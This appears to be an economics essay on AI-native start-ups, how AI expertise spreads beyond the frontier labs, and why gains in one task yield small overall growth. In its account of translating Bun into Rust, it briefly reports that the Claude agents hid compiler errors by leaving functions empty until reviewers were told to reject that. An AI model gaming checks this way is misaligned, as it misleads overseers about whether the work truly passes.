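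The AI-native firms had 25 per cent fewer staff than their peers. Their share of engineers was 13 per cent greater, their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 per cent lower, and their hierarchy was half a level flatter. Investors still valued them about as highly as those peers. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a staff gap of only 12 per cent in the wider sample.

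HCAMag also gives the raw averages for Y Combinator, about 13 employees at AI start-ups and 42 at the others. Most of that gap of nearly 70 per cent seems to come from differences in the companies' age and industry. Differences the researchers couldn't measure may well account for some of the remaining 25 per cent. For example, The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that recruits at AI-native firms tend to be senior, based in Silicon Valley and from elite universities. Such people might have built a lean company without AI, and there aren't enough of them to staff every firm. Founders also choose whether to call their company an AI start-up, and some may do so because investors like the label.

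The valuations also don't show that these firms produce as much as their larger peers. If two start-ups are each worth $20 million and one has 15 employees while the other has 20, the smaller one has a third more value per employee, even if neither has sold anything. Investors pay for the profits they expect, and in 2024 they expected a lot from AI. Having fewer employees needn't mean lower costs either. In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, Walker (2026) of Carta, which sells services to start-ups, writes that AI start-ups spend as much as ever but have shifted money from salaries to fees for using models. Those fees pay for another company's output, so we would subtract them from a firm's sales to measure what it adds to the economy.

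Kim and Koning found that the products AI start-ups sell explain their small size better than the tools their employees use. AI start-ups named tools such as coding assistants in job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other firms, but firms that named them were no smaller once the researchers accounted for other differences. Firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer staff than comparable firms. Gamma, for example, sells software that makes presentations. Customers type a request and revise the result themselves, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users. A design agency could give all its designers the same model and still need a designer for every client. Job advertisements are a crude guide to what people use at work, but the finding suggests that a firm can't become AI-native just by buying the tools the labs use.

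Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, avoid part of the selection problem by following 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before anyone could plan a company around ChatGPT. They compared more exposed firms, whose staff did many tasks that AI could take over, with less exposed ones. Within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, full exposure was associated with an 8 per cent cut in staff. Average exposure was 31 per cent, so if the effect is proportional, a typical firm cut about 2.5 per cent of its staff.

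The more exposed firms also became 20 per cent more likely to reach the top quarter for sales, and their contributions to software projects on GitHub rose by 64 per cent. The GitHub figure covers only the fifth of firms that Gupta and colleagues could match to GitHub and, like lines of code, it measures activity rather than value. Still, output seems to have risen while staff numbers fell, which is better evidence of productivity than any valuation. Founders who could code made the largest staff cuts.

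Founders disagree widely about how many people AI saves them. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups, with 16 employees on average. *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, a summary of their working paper, reports that founders who used AI thought, on average, that their firm would need 55 per cent more staff without it. The median answer was 17 per cent and the most common was zero, so a few high estimates evidently pull up the average. The average answer implies a firm about 35 per cent smaller than it would be without AI, and the median answer implies one about 15 per cent smaller.

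Founders who had deliberately built AI into their firm's procedures gave an average of 91 per cent, compared with 24 per cent among those whose employees used it as they liked. These are guesses about hypothetical firms, and founders who reorganised may tend to think it helped. But the difference fits the mapping problem, which is the difficulty a firm has in finding where AI creates value in its own production. An experiment with 515 start-ups tested this problem directly.

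Delegation also depends on trust. When the researchers asked about customer service, founders put the average probability of giving the work to people using AI at 74 per cent, and of giving it to AI alone at 39 per cent. Founders who rated the AI equally highly still made quite different choices. Many founders don't want to delegate, even though a small firm can do so quickly.

### One engineer and 64 agents

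*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an unusually small team at Anthropic used Claude to translate the whole of Bun, a large program, into the Rust programming language in 11 days. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025, so the account comes from an Anthropic employee using a model that the company had not yet released.

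Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Sumner was tired of fixing crashes caused by memory mistakes and wanted to use Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections.

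Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. On that guess, the calendar time fell by a factor of 33 and the human time by a factor of about 100. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He adds that his team would never have spent a year on it, so the saving is less valuable than it sounds.

The task was exceptionally easy to check. The existing program defined what the new one had to do. Rust's compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents could divide up and fix. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, which both versions could run, so Sumner could reuse the million or so checks unchanged. Few companies have such a complete description of what they want, and a team designing a new product has none.

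Sumner still had to supervise and coordinate his 64 agents. They formed 2,016 possible pairs, and early on they undid each other's changes. He split them across four copies of the code, much as a company divides a department into teams, and banned the commands that caused the trouble. Later the agents removed errors by leaving functions empty, until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

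He could also decide for himself that the result was good enough. At the end of the 11 days, once every test had passed, he tried some commands and merged more than a million lines. Anthropic first shipped the new version inside Claude Code on 17 June, about five weeks later, and Willison found traces of the Rust files in the program that users download. Sumner's team also had to fix 19 known bugs that the translation had introduced. A bank might well have taken a year rather than five weeks to release the new version, and the speed of the translation would then hardly have mattered.

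### Could new firms replace slow ones?

Old companies may never learn to work like this, but their customers can move to firms that do. The Offsetting Behaviour blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) makes this argument in reply to Citadel Securities, a trading firm that expected slow-moving institutions to delay AI's effects. It argues that if the productivity gap between firms grows large enough, the less productive ones should go out of business. Surveys might then find few workers who rely heavily on AI, even though the firms that employ them hold much of the market. The post is rightly tentative, since very productive and very unproductive firms already coexist in the same industries.

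How much an industry gains when new firms replace old ones depends on how quickly work moves to the new firms. Suppose new firms produce twice as much per hour as old firms, which never improve. If 2 per cent of the old firms' remaining hours move to new firms each year, the new firms have 18 per cent of all hours after ten years. The industry's output per hour is then 18 per cent higher, a gain of about 1.7 per cent a year. If 10 per cent of the remaining hours move each year, the gain is about 5.1 per cent a year. Faster movement can matter more than better firms. If the new firms are three times as productive as the old ones but only 2 per cent of the remaining hours move each year, the gain is about 3.2 per cent a year.

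So far, AI seems to have increased entry only modestly. Gupta and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, 6 per cent more start-ups formed in the more exposed markets. In the example, 6 per cent more entry would raise the yearly movement from 2 to 2.12 per cent and the new firms' share after ten years from 18 to 19 per cent. These figures may overstate the effect, because the average start-up also became 4 per cent smaller and total employment in these markets hardly changed.

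Sales could shift to new firms faster than workers do. A company like Gamma can take on another million customers without hiring a thousand people, so in industries where software can do the whole job, new firms might win most of the market within a few years. But that would require old firms to lose customers, and one with loyal customers and paid-off equipment can survive for a long time despite poor productivity. It can also buy the newcomer, as Anthropic bought Bun.

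Entering many industries takes more than better software. Banks, airlines and hospitals need licences. Railways, electricity grids and chip factories need enormous amounts of capital, as do the frontier labs. Defence contractors and suppliers of government computer systems often hold multi-year contracts, so a better rival may have to wait before it can bid. Four people might write a better scheduling system than any hospital now has, but they can't take over a hospital's patients. They have to sell the system to the hospital and wait for the hospital to change how it works.

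## Scarce expertise and how it spreads

A hospital that buys a better scheduling system needs someone who can fit it to how its wards work. Few people have put frontier AI to use inside an organisation, and fewer have trained a frontier model. If the labs are fast mainly because they employ most of the people who know how to do these things, other organisations can speed up only as fast as that knowledge reaches them.

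### How concentrated the talent is

The labs are far from employing most of the highly talented people. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the figures from the company's stock-market filing. Those totals include lawyers and sales staff as well as researchers. In his conversation with Cowen, Patel put the American labour force at 164 million and supposed that one worker in a thousand is a genius, which makes 164,000 geniuses. Even if every Anthropic employee were one of them, the company would have hired only about 3 per cent of the total.

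Loosely defined AI skills aren't very rare. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) found about 1.2 million people in a careers database whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI skills, roughly 0.2 per cent of everyone in it. Experience of training models at the largest scale is much scarcer, because only a handful of companies offer it.

Those companies bid hard for it. Meta reportedly offered some leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Only a few stars received such offers, but the labs' overall wage bills are also very high. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, about $322,000 per employee, or $1.3 million at an annual rate. Nearly two thirds of that was stock, and the average covers all staff, so it doesn't show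 what a typical researcher earns. Still, personnel took only about 15 per cent of the company's revenue over the first nine months of 2026, because revenue per employee was so high. A firm that takes in $300,000 a year per employee can't match Anthropic's spending per employee.

The labs also recruit from one another. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Universities had already lost much of their share of new researchers. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 per cent in 2011. So more of the people who might have taught the next generation and published what they learned now work for companies that keep their methods secret.

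### Selection and environment

The labs' staff may get a lot done because the labs select people who would be productive anywhere, or because the labs' tools, computing power and colleagues make them productive. Suppose an engineer gets twice as much done as the average engineer wherever she works, and a lab's environment multiplies that by 1.5, making her three times as productive as average. Other firms could in principle all copy the environment that provides the factor of 1.5, but a firm that hires her to gain the factor of 2 takes her away from another firm.

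Anthropic relies on both. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass", when the company had deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality. He said it had concentrated on senior people from top companies and on "theoretical physicists who learn fast". A physicist who has never trained a language model has to learn how at the lab, so even this selective policy depends on a workplace where people can learn.

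Since then the company has grown more than fivefold, and each engineer produces far more code. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Better recruits can't explain a change of that size, so most of it must come from the environment, specifically Claude. But Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level. If both figures measure the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and it's hard to believe that useful work rose as much.

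Following engineers from one employer to another would help show whether labs hire unusually productive people or make people more productive. If an engineer leaves a lab and is no more productive than her new colleagues, she probably owed her earlier output to the lab. If she keeps her advantage, she may already have been exceptional when she joined, or she may have learned something at the lab that she took with her. Her output before she joined would help distinguish these cases. A lab could also compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, though it has little reason to publish the result.

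In October 2025, a few months after its reported offers, Meta laid off about 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign that a company can have top talent without being able to turn it into organisational capability. The layoffs are weak evidence for that, since a company may cut jobs after a hiring spree simply because teams overlap.

### Cowen's bundles and Patel's copies

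Cowen instead thinks that people with the right combination of traits are scarce. He told Patel that very successful people score about nine out of ten in eight or nine areas, go off the top of the scale in one, and are very determined. Intelligence is only one of these traits, and he thinks it is not especially important.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a job takes eight traits, one person in ten is strong enough in each, and the traits are independent. Then one person in 100 million has all eight, or one or two people in the American labour force. In reality traits tend to go together, so people with all eight are more common than this, but a country can still have plenty of clever people and hardly anyone who could run a frontier lab.

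The bundle might also explain why employers pay little for intelligence alone, since extra intelligence is of limited use to someone who lacks the other seven traits. In a related economic idea, the O-ring model, one weak step can ruin a whole product. Cowen called the wage return to IQ "pretty insignificant" but gave no figures. Hanushek and colleagues, in *Returns to Skills around the World* (2015), found that adults who scored one standard deviation higher on a numeracy test earned about 18 per cent more on average across 23 countries, and about 28 per cent more in the United States. Numeracy isn't IQ, and part of the gap may reflect schooling, but the return seems modest rather than insignificant. At the American rate, someone two standard deviations above average would earn less than twice the average wage, while the labs have offered star researchers hundreds of times that amount.

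Patel replied that AI systems will have the other traits too. He said they will be more conscientious than people, they will work around the clock, and if a regulator wants deference, they will write it the best report it has ever seen. If he is right, the scarcity Cowen describes disappears, because AI systems, unlike people, can be copied. A developer that has trained one system with all these traits can run as many copies as it has chips for.

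Cowen accepted that the AI systems would be smart and conscientious and still expected only slow growth. Later in the conversation he suggested that courage, which may be harder to copy, is scarce in most organisations. He thinks founders reduce the need for it, because staff find it hard to refuse when someone like Mark Zuckerberg decides that Meta will change direction. But much of a founder's influence comes from authority rather than personality, so a company could run a thousand copies of a bold AI manager and its employees might still not agree to follow any of them.

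If Patel is right, pay for exceptional people should fall once AI systems have the full bundle, and a firm should be able to multiply its best team by renting more computing power. If Cowen is right, better AI should make people with rare bundles more valuable, and the firm's thousand extra workers should spend much of their time waiting for someone to approve their work. Anthropic's wage bill rose about 3.5-fold in a year, which fits Cowen's prediction, though much of the rise comes from a larger workforce and a higher share price. The rise doesn't refute Patel, because he thinks today's models still lack an essential trait, the ability to learn on the job.

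### What papers leave out

Expertise can also be scarce because the people who have it can't fully explain it. The best-known study of such tacit knowledge dates from the early 1970s, when the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. They all had access to articles describing the design.

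Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, usually through visits, telephone calls or a move between laboratories. Talking to a go-between who understood the theory but hadn't built a laser was not enough, and even those who had talked to a successful builder sometimes failed, partly because the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. The length of an electrical lead, for instance, could decide whether the laser worked. A scientist who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without realising that it was important, and so would never have thought to mention it in an article.

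Training a large AI model also depends on unpublished know-how. A paper can describe a model's design and the amount of data, but it usually leaves out the dozens of runs that failed, and its writers may not know which of their habits prevented other failures. Access to the finished model doesn't provide this knowledge, any more than owning a laser teaches someone to build one.

The comparison has limits. Collins's scientists wanted to build a laser, while most firms only want to use AI. The scientists also couldn't get help from an AI model trained on nearly everything written about the subject, although it would have been trained on the same incomplete articles.

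### How know-how leaves the labs

When people change jobs they take their tacit knowledge with them, and economists can trace the moves. Wang and colleagues used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI workers into American public companies, and compared the hiring with the accounts of 3,502 of these companies. For each one they calculated an "AI pool", which is the average share of AI workers at the employers it had recruited from in the past five years, weighted by the number of AI recruits from each. A company that hired six AI workers from an employer with 10 per cent AI staff and four from an employer with 1 per cent has a pool of

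0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%

Wang and colleagues then asked whether companies with larger pools sold more, allowing for their materials, capital, AI staff and other staff. The elasticity was about 0.005, so a company that doubled its pool could expect about 0.35 per cent more sales from the same inputs. Earlier studies found larger effects for general IT workers, but those workers were ten times as large a share of the workforce. For this reason, they conclude that AI know-how spills over two to three times as strongly. That is a fair comparison per worker, but it doesn't make the total gain any larger.

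The gain depended on where the recruits came from. Wang and colleagues scored the recruits' former employers on how flat their hierarchies were and on their use of the lean start-up method, in which a company tests rough prototypes on customers and quickly revises them. When they included either score in the calculation, the size of the AI pool no longer had a clear effect of its own, which suggests that recruits from employers that were neither flat nor lean brought little. When they included both scores, only flatness still mattered. AI workers from flat and lean employers also tended to have more varied duties and got larger pay rises when they moved.

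This result seems to support the idea that the labs' working methods can spread through job moves, but it relies on an odd measure of flatness. The measure is a firm's number of employees divided by its number of levels, with at most 12 levels counted. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 30 employees and three levels scores 10. High scores therefore belong mainly to large companies, and the result may partly mean that firms benefit from recruiting from large companies, as the earlier research on IT found.

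Better companies may also attract better recruits. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a rival, and found effects in the same direction. But the results can't show whether flat firms taught their staff something useful or simply hired good people. The data also end in 2023, when few companies had much experience with generative AI.

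Products reach far more organisations than recruits do, but they carry less know-how. A firm that pays to use Claude gets the model's abilities without learning how Anthropic produced them. A firm can also download an open-weight model and adapt it to its own work, but the weights don't show which data the developers discarded or how they fixed a training run that was going wrong.

However, rival developers can learn a good deal from a model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service. Mint says these probably include labs that train their own models on Claude's responses. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so that share would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though some of it must come from other kinds of violation. Training on another model's answers can copy part of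 what that model does, but it doesn't pass on the developers' ability to build the next one.

Ordinary firms don't need that ability, but they do need to know where a model would be useful in their own work, and no lab can tell them in advance. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices. The clinicians know where the time goes in a shift and what good care requires, while the engineers know what Claude can do. People usually have to meet to combine this knowledge.

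Consultants offer to bring the two together. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports that OpenAI wants to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026, and that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers, or $10,000 each, by the end of 2027. The first trainees include engineers from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey. Collins's go-betweens are a reason for caution, because a certified consultant may never have put an AI system into service. Arnaud Fournier, the chief technology officer of OpenAI's deployment business, says of the large consultancies in The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices* that it is "hard to keep up with the technology". He has an interest in saying so, because his engineers may compete with them for work.

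### Engineers inside client firms

The labs now also send their own people to work with customers. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes a forward deployed engineer as a software engineer who alternates between a customer's team and the supplier's product team. The data-analysis company Palantir developed the role in the mid-2000s because its software was nearly unusable without heavy customisation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook*. Over time, the engineers' work for particular clients produced components that Palantir could reuse for others.

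Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a business for this work in May 2026. Anthropic's venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs serves mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, which can't build such systems themselves. Fortune (2026) put its committed capital at about $1.5 billion. The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms and consultancies, and with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy that OpenAI had agreed to buy. In July it bought a second firm, Northslope (Dina, 2026). DeployCo sells help with the mapping problem. Its engineers first look for where AI could create the most value, then choose a few procedures with the client's leaders and build systems that connect the models to the client's data and controls (OpenAI,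 2026).

Both operations are still small. Mint cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions, that the two labs together had about 800 forward deployed engineers in mid-November 2026. A client typically gets between one and five of them, for a few months to several years. If they work in teams of three and each job takes six months, all 800 could complete about 530 jobs a year. DeployCo's partners have stakes in more than 2,000 companies, and serving each of them once would take nearly four years. OpenAI says that more than a million businesses have adopted its products, and serving each of those once would take almost 1,900 years. Adding Anthropic's 10,000 trainees would reduce that to about 140 years.

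Most of those million businesses are probably too small to need such a team, and a few hundred very large companies account for a lot of output. But the arithmetic is still why Palantir's reusable components matter. If engineers can turn what they learn at one bank into a product that the next bank installs by itself, know-how can spread as fast as software. Otherwise, each bank will need its own solution, and know-how will spread only as fast as engineers can be hired. Fournier says his engineers do carry lessons back to OpenAI's product and research teams.

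The labs have published very little about results. The clearest example comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank, which 赵 describes in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. After a team at the bank had worked for months on an application for analysing credit risk, an OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent. Cutting errors by about half is a substantial improvement, and it fits Collins's finding, since the team got further with an experienced visitor than it had alone. But BBVA is a founding partner in DeployCo, and nobody has reported whether the bank now makes better loans or spends fewer hours on them.

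OpenAI's sales provide indirect evidence. Its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, attributed to earlier investments. Customers evidently expect to benefit, but they were paying for many things besides visiting engineers. Even Fournier has no general formula for calculating the return on an AI project.

### Whether AI reduces the need for experts

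AI models may be the best way to spread expertise, if they can pass on what experts know. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it could pass on habits that those agents might never have been able to describe. Tacit knowledge can therefore spread without personal contact when a firm has thousands of recorded examples of people using it.

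*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, consultants who had scored below average before using it improved by 43 per cent, and those who had scored above average improved by 17 per cent. But on a task designed to be beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not. So the tool reduced the need for expertise only on tasks it could do reliably, and people still had to know which tasks those were.

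Both studies used older models that gave advice or wrote drafts. Agents that carry out whole tasks may favour experts, because people still have to choose what to do and check the result. Suppose a novice picks a worthwhile project 30 per cent of the time and an expert 80 per cent, and each can finish two projects a month. On average, the novice completes 0.6 useful projects a month and the expert 1.6. If agents let each of them finish ten, those averages rise fivefold, to 3 and 8. The gap between them also grows, from one useful project a month to five, and the novice now produces seven useless ones that somebody has to identify.

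There is less evidence for this second pattern. In an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI advice helped those whose businesses were already doing well and hurt the others. Among American start-ups, founders who could code cut the most staff after ChatGPT's release. At Bun, it was the creator who noticed that his agents were hiding errors. In all three cases, people who already knew the work were better placed to benefit from the tool, though none of the cases shows that experts gain more from agents in general.

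Employers seem to be acting on this. AI-native firms hire fewer beginners than comparable start-ups, and the labs advertised more jobs for forward deployed engineers in November 2026 than ever before. A firm that gives its simplest work to agents saves money at once. But juniors have traditionally learned by doing that work beside experienced colleagues, which is also how Collins's scientists learned to build their lasers. A firm that stops training juniors will eventually have to hire its experts elsewhere.

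## Why a large gain in one activity becomes a small gain overall

A firm can buy good tools and hire people who know how to use them, yet its total output may hardly rise. A gain in one part of a job produces a smaller gain in the job as a whole, which may be why Amodei guessed that Anthropic had sped up overall by only 15 to 20 per cent, even though some of its engineers had stopped writing code.

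### One fast step in a longer job

Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on a report, five of them reading documents and five interviewing people. An AI model makes the reading ten times faster, so it takes half an hour, but the interviews still take five hours. The report now takes 5.5 hours instead of 10, which makes the work 1.82 times faster.

For the general formula, let s be the share of the time that goes into the activity AI speeds up, and let k be the speed-up factor for that activity. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − s and the rest now takes s/k. The whole job becomes

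1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. With s = 0.5 and k = 10, that is 1.82 again. With k = 100 it is 1.98, and it can never exceed 2, because the five hours of interviews remain even if the reading takes no time at all. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Once the reading is ten times faster, the analyst would gain more by speeding up the interviews by 20 per cent, which brings the total to 2.14, than by making the reading instantaneous.

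The formula shows how Amodei's engineers could report large gains while his guess for the whole company is much smaller, and both could be right. If, for illustration, coding tools made a fifth of the work at Anthropic four times as fast, the work as a whole would be about 18 per cent faster.

The analyst can spend the saved hours on interviews, but a firm can't always move its staff between tasks this way. If it employs five readers and five interviewers who can't do each other's jobs, faster reading produces no extra reports. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, covers both extremes. In its default setting, workers move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do. The remaining tasks hold back growth much more in the other setting, where workers don't move at all.

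### How easily one input replaces another

The analyst might also respond by changing the report. If reading is nearly free, she could read far more and interview fewer people. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ (sigma). In a standard production function with two equally weighted inputs, X and Z, output is

(½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

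Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and X then rises to 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (½ × 0.1 + ½), or 1.82. This is the same calculation as in the first example, so Amdahl's law is a special case of the formula. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ × √10 + ½)², or 4.33. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(X × Z) and output is 3.16.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input rises tenfold | Output when one input becomes unlimited |
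|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output. At 1 or above, enough of the plentiful input can make up for any shortage of the other. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity, rising from 1.35 times initial output at 0.3 to about 5 times at 0.7.

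The available estimates fall roughly in that range. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti list studies of how easily machinery and other capital replace labour. A literature review finds an average of 0.3, and recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They argue that the published figures are upper limits for this elasticity, because the estimates also count tasks that firms shift from workers to machines.

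Computers provide further evidence. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though firms use far more computing power. An elasticity below 1 predicts this decline, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use grows.

All this evidence concerns machines that could do only part of what people do. Jones and Tonetti assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within any single task, and that the low elasticity applies between tasks, such as reading and interviewing. So if a future model can also conduct the interviews, the bottleneck disappears even though the elasticity hasn't changed. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) notes that treating AI as a perfect substitute for labour as a whole requires an elasticity far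 above existing estimates. That is a good reason not to assume perfect substitution today, but estimates based on earlier technology, such as tractors and spreadsheets, can't rule it out for later systems.

### One weak step

These formulas deal with quantities, while *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) deals with quality. Kremer named his model after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though many of its thousands of other components worked.

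In the O-ring model, each step has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the step on average. A step at 0.95 might go perfectly 95 times out of 100 and ruin the product the other five. We multiply the qualities of all the steps to get the value of the output. With nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.70, the product keeps 0.64 of its full value. If AI raises the nine good steps to 0.999, the product keeps only 0.69. Raising the weak step from 0.70 to 0.80, with the others at 0.99, gives 0.73.

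This model assumes that quantity can't replace quality. A restaurant can't make up for the lack of one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones, and by the same logic a thousand copies of an AI system that all make the same mistake are no better than one. The assumption doesn't fit jobs where a computer can check the answers, as in much of AI research, because a lab can discard the bad attempts and keep the one that worked.

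The model also predicts that the best workers will cluster together. Suppose a job has two steps, and of four workers, two have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.6. If each strong worker joins a weak one, each pair produces 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, for a total of 1.08. If the strong workers pair up, they produce 0.81 and the weak pair produces 0.36, for a total of 1.17. A firm with strong staff therefore gains most from another strong recruit and will outbid other firms for her. Over many steps, small differences in quality also become large differences in output. Ten steps at 0.99 give 0.90, while ten at 0.95 give 0.60.

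Kremer used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local firms. *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill* (Kremer and Maskin, 1996) found that as wages became more unequal in the United States, Britain and France, high-skill and low-skill workers increasingly worked in separate firms. Outsourcing could produce the same pattern, since a bank that hires a cleaning company no longer employs cleaners. But Kremer's model fits the frontier labs well, with their "talent density" and very high pay. It also implies that a better AI model is worth most to the team with the fewest other weaknesses. A lab would then gain more from its own AI model than a firm with unreliable records and slow managers, even if both paid the same price.

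The gain also depends on the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies jobs in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a "chain". Suppose AI can do five of a job's ten steps. If the five are consecutive, a person hands over the work once and checks it once. If they alternate with steps that people do, someone has to hand over and check the work five times, which may take longer than doing those steps themselves. A firm may therefore do best to give AI a step that a person does better, if that joins two chains into one. The paper also finds that in practice AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones.

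Gains may arrive in jumps. Several model releases in a row might add almost nothing, because every chain of automated tasks still stops at the same human step, and then a release that can take over that step might add a great deal. So a firm can't reliably predict later gains by extrapolating from the small ones it measures now.

### Why the slow part grows

As a basic rule, cutting the cost of one activity lowers the economy's total costs in proportion to that activity's share of them. If software accounts for 2 per cent of a bank's costs and AI halves the cost of software, the bank's total costs fall by 1 per cent. Growth works the same way. If half the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half by 1 per cent, the whole grows by 5.5 per cent.

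But those shares don't stay at half. The standard example is a string quartet, which needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did 200 years ago. Other industries have meanwhile become far more productive and pay far higher wages. Musicians could leave for those industries, so their pay has to rise too, and concerts become more expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Prices fall in the industries that became more productive, and unless customers buy enough extra to make up for it, their share of all spending shrinks.

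If the fast half of the economy shrinks to 20 per cent of spending, growth falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 per cent, even though both parts are still improving as quickly as before. This shift in spending would take about 16 years at an elasticity of 0.5 and about seven at 0.3. Eventually the economy would grow at little more than 1 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti take the argument to its limit by asking what would happen if AI made some activity infinitely productive. If the activity accounts for a share s of costs today, total output rises by a factor of

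(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by about 0.9 per cent at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they assume makes up a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, an infinite supply of this work would raise output by about 19 per cent (their paper gives 18).

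These results seem very small, but they depend heavily on the assumed elasticity. Unlimited cognitive work raises output by 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triples it at 0.75. The calculation also holds the rest of the economy fixed. If the accountants and programmers whom AI replaced retrained as nurses and electricians, they would add to output where it is scarce.

### Cowen's bottlenecks and the replies

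Cowen draws on both cost disease and the O-ring model. In his conversation with Patel, he guessed that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy. He expects them to use AI badly and thinks better rivals would take some 30 years to replace them. He gave the example of a committee at a mid-tier state university planning how to use AI in the curriculum. He predicted that the committee would write a report that sounded like GPT-4, and that everything except the report would be bottlenecked.

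Regulation is one of his bottlenecks, since having ten times as many drug ideas helps little if the number of approvals stays the same. He lists many others, including energy and employees who hate AI. He also expects opposition to grow as AI succeeds, from people who raised their children for a different kind of world and don't want this one.

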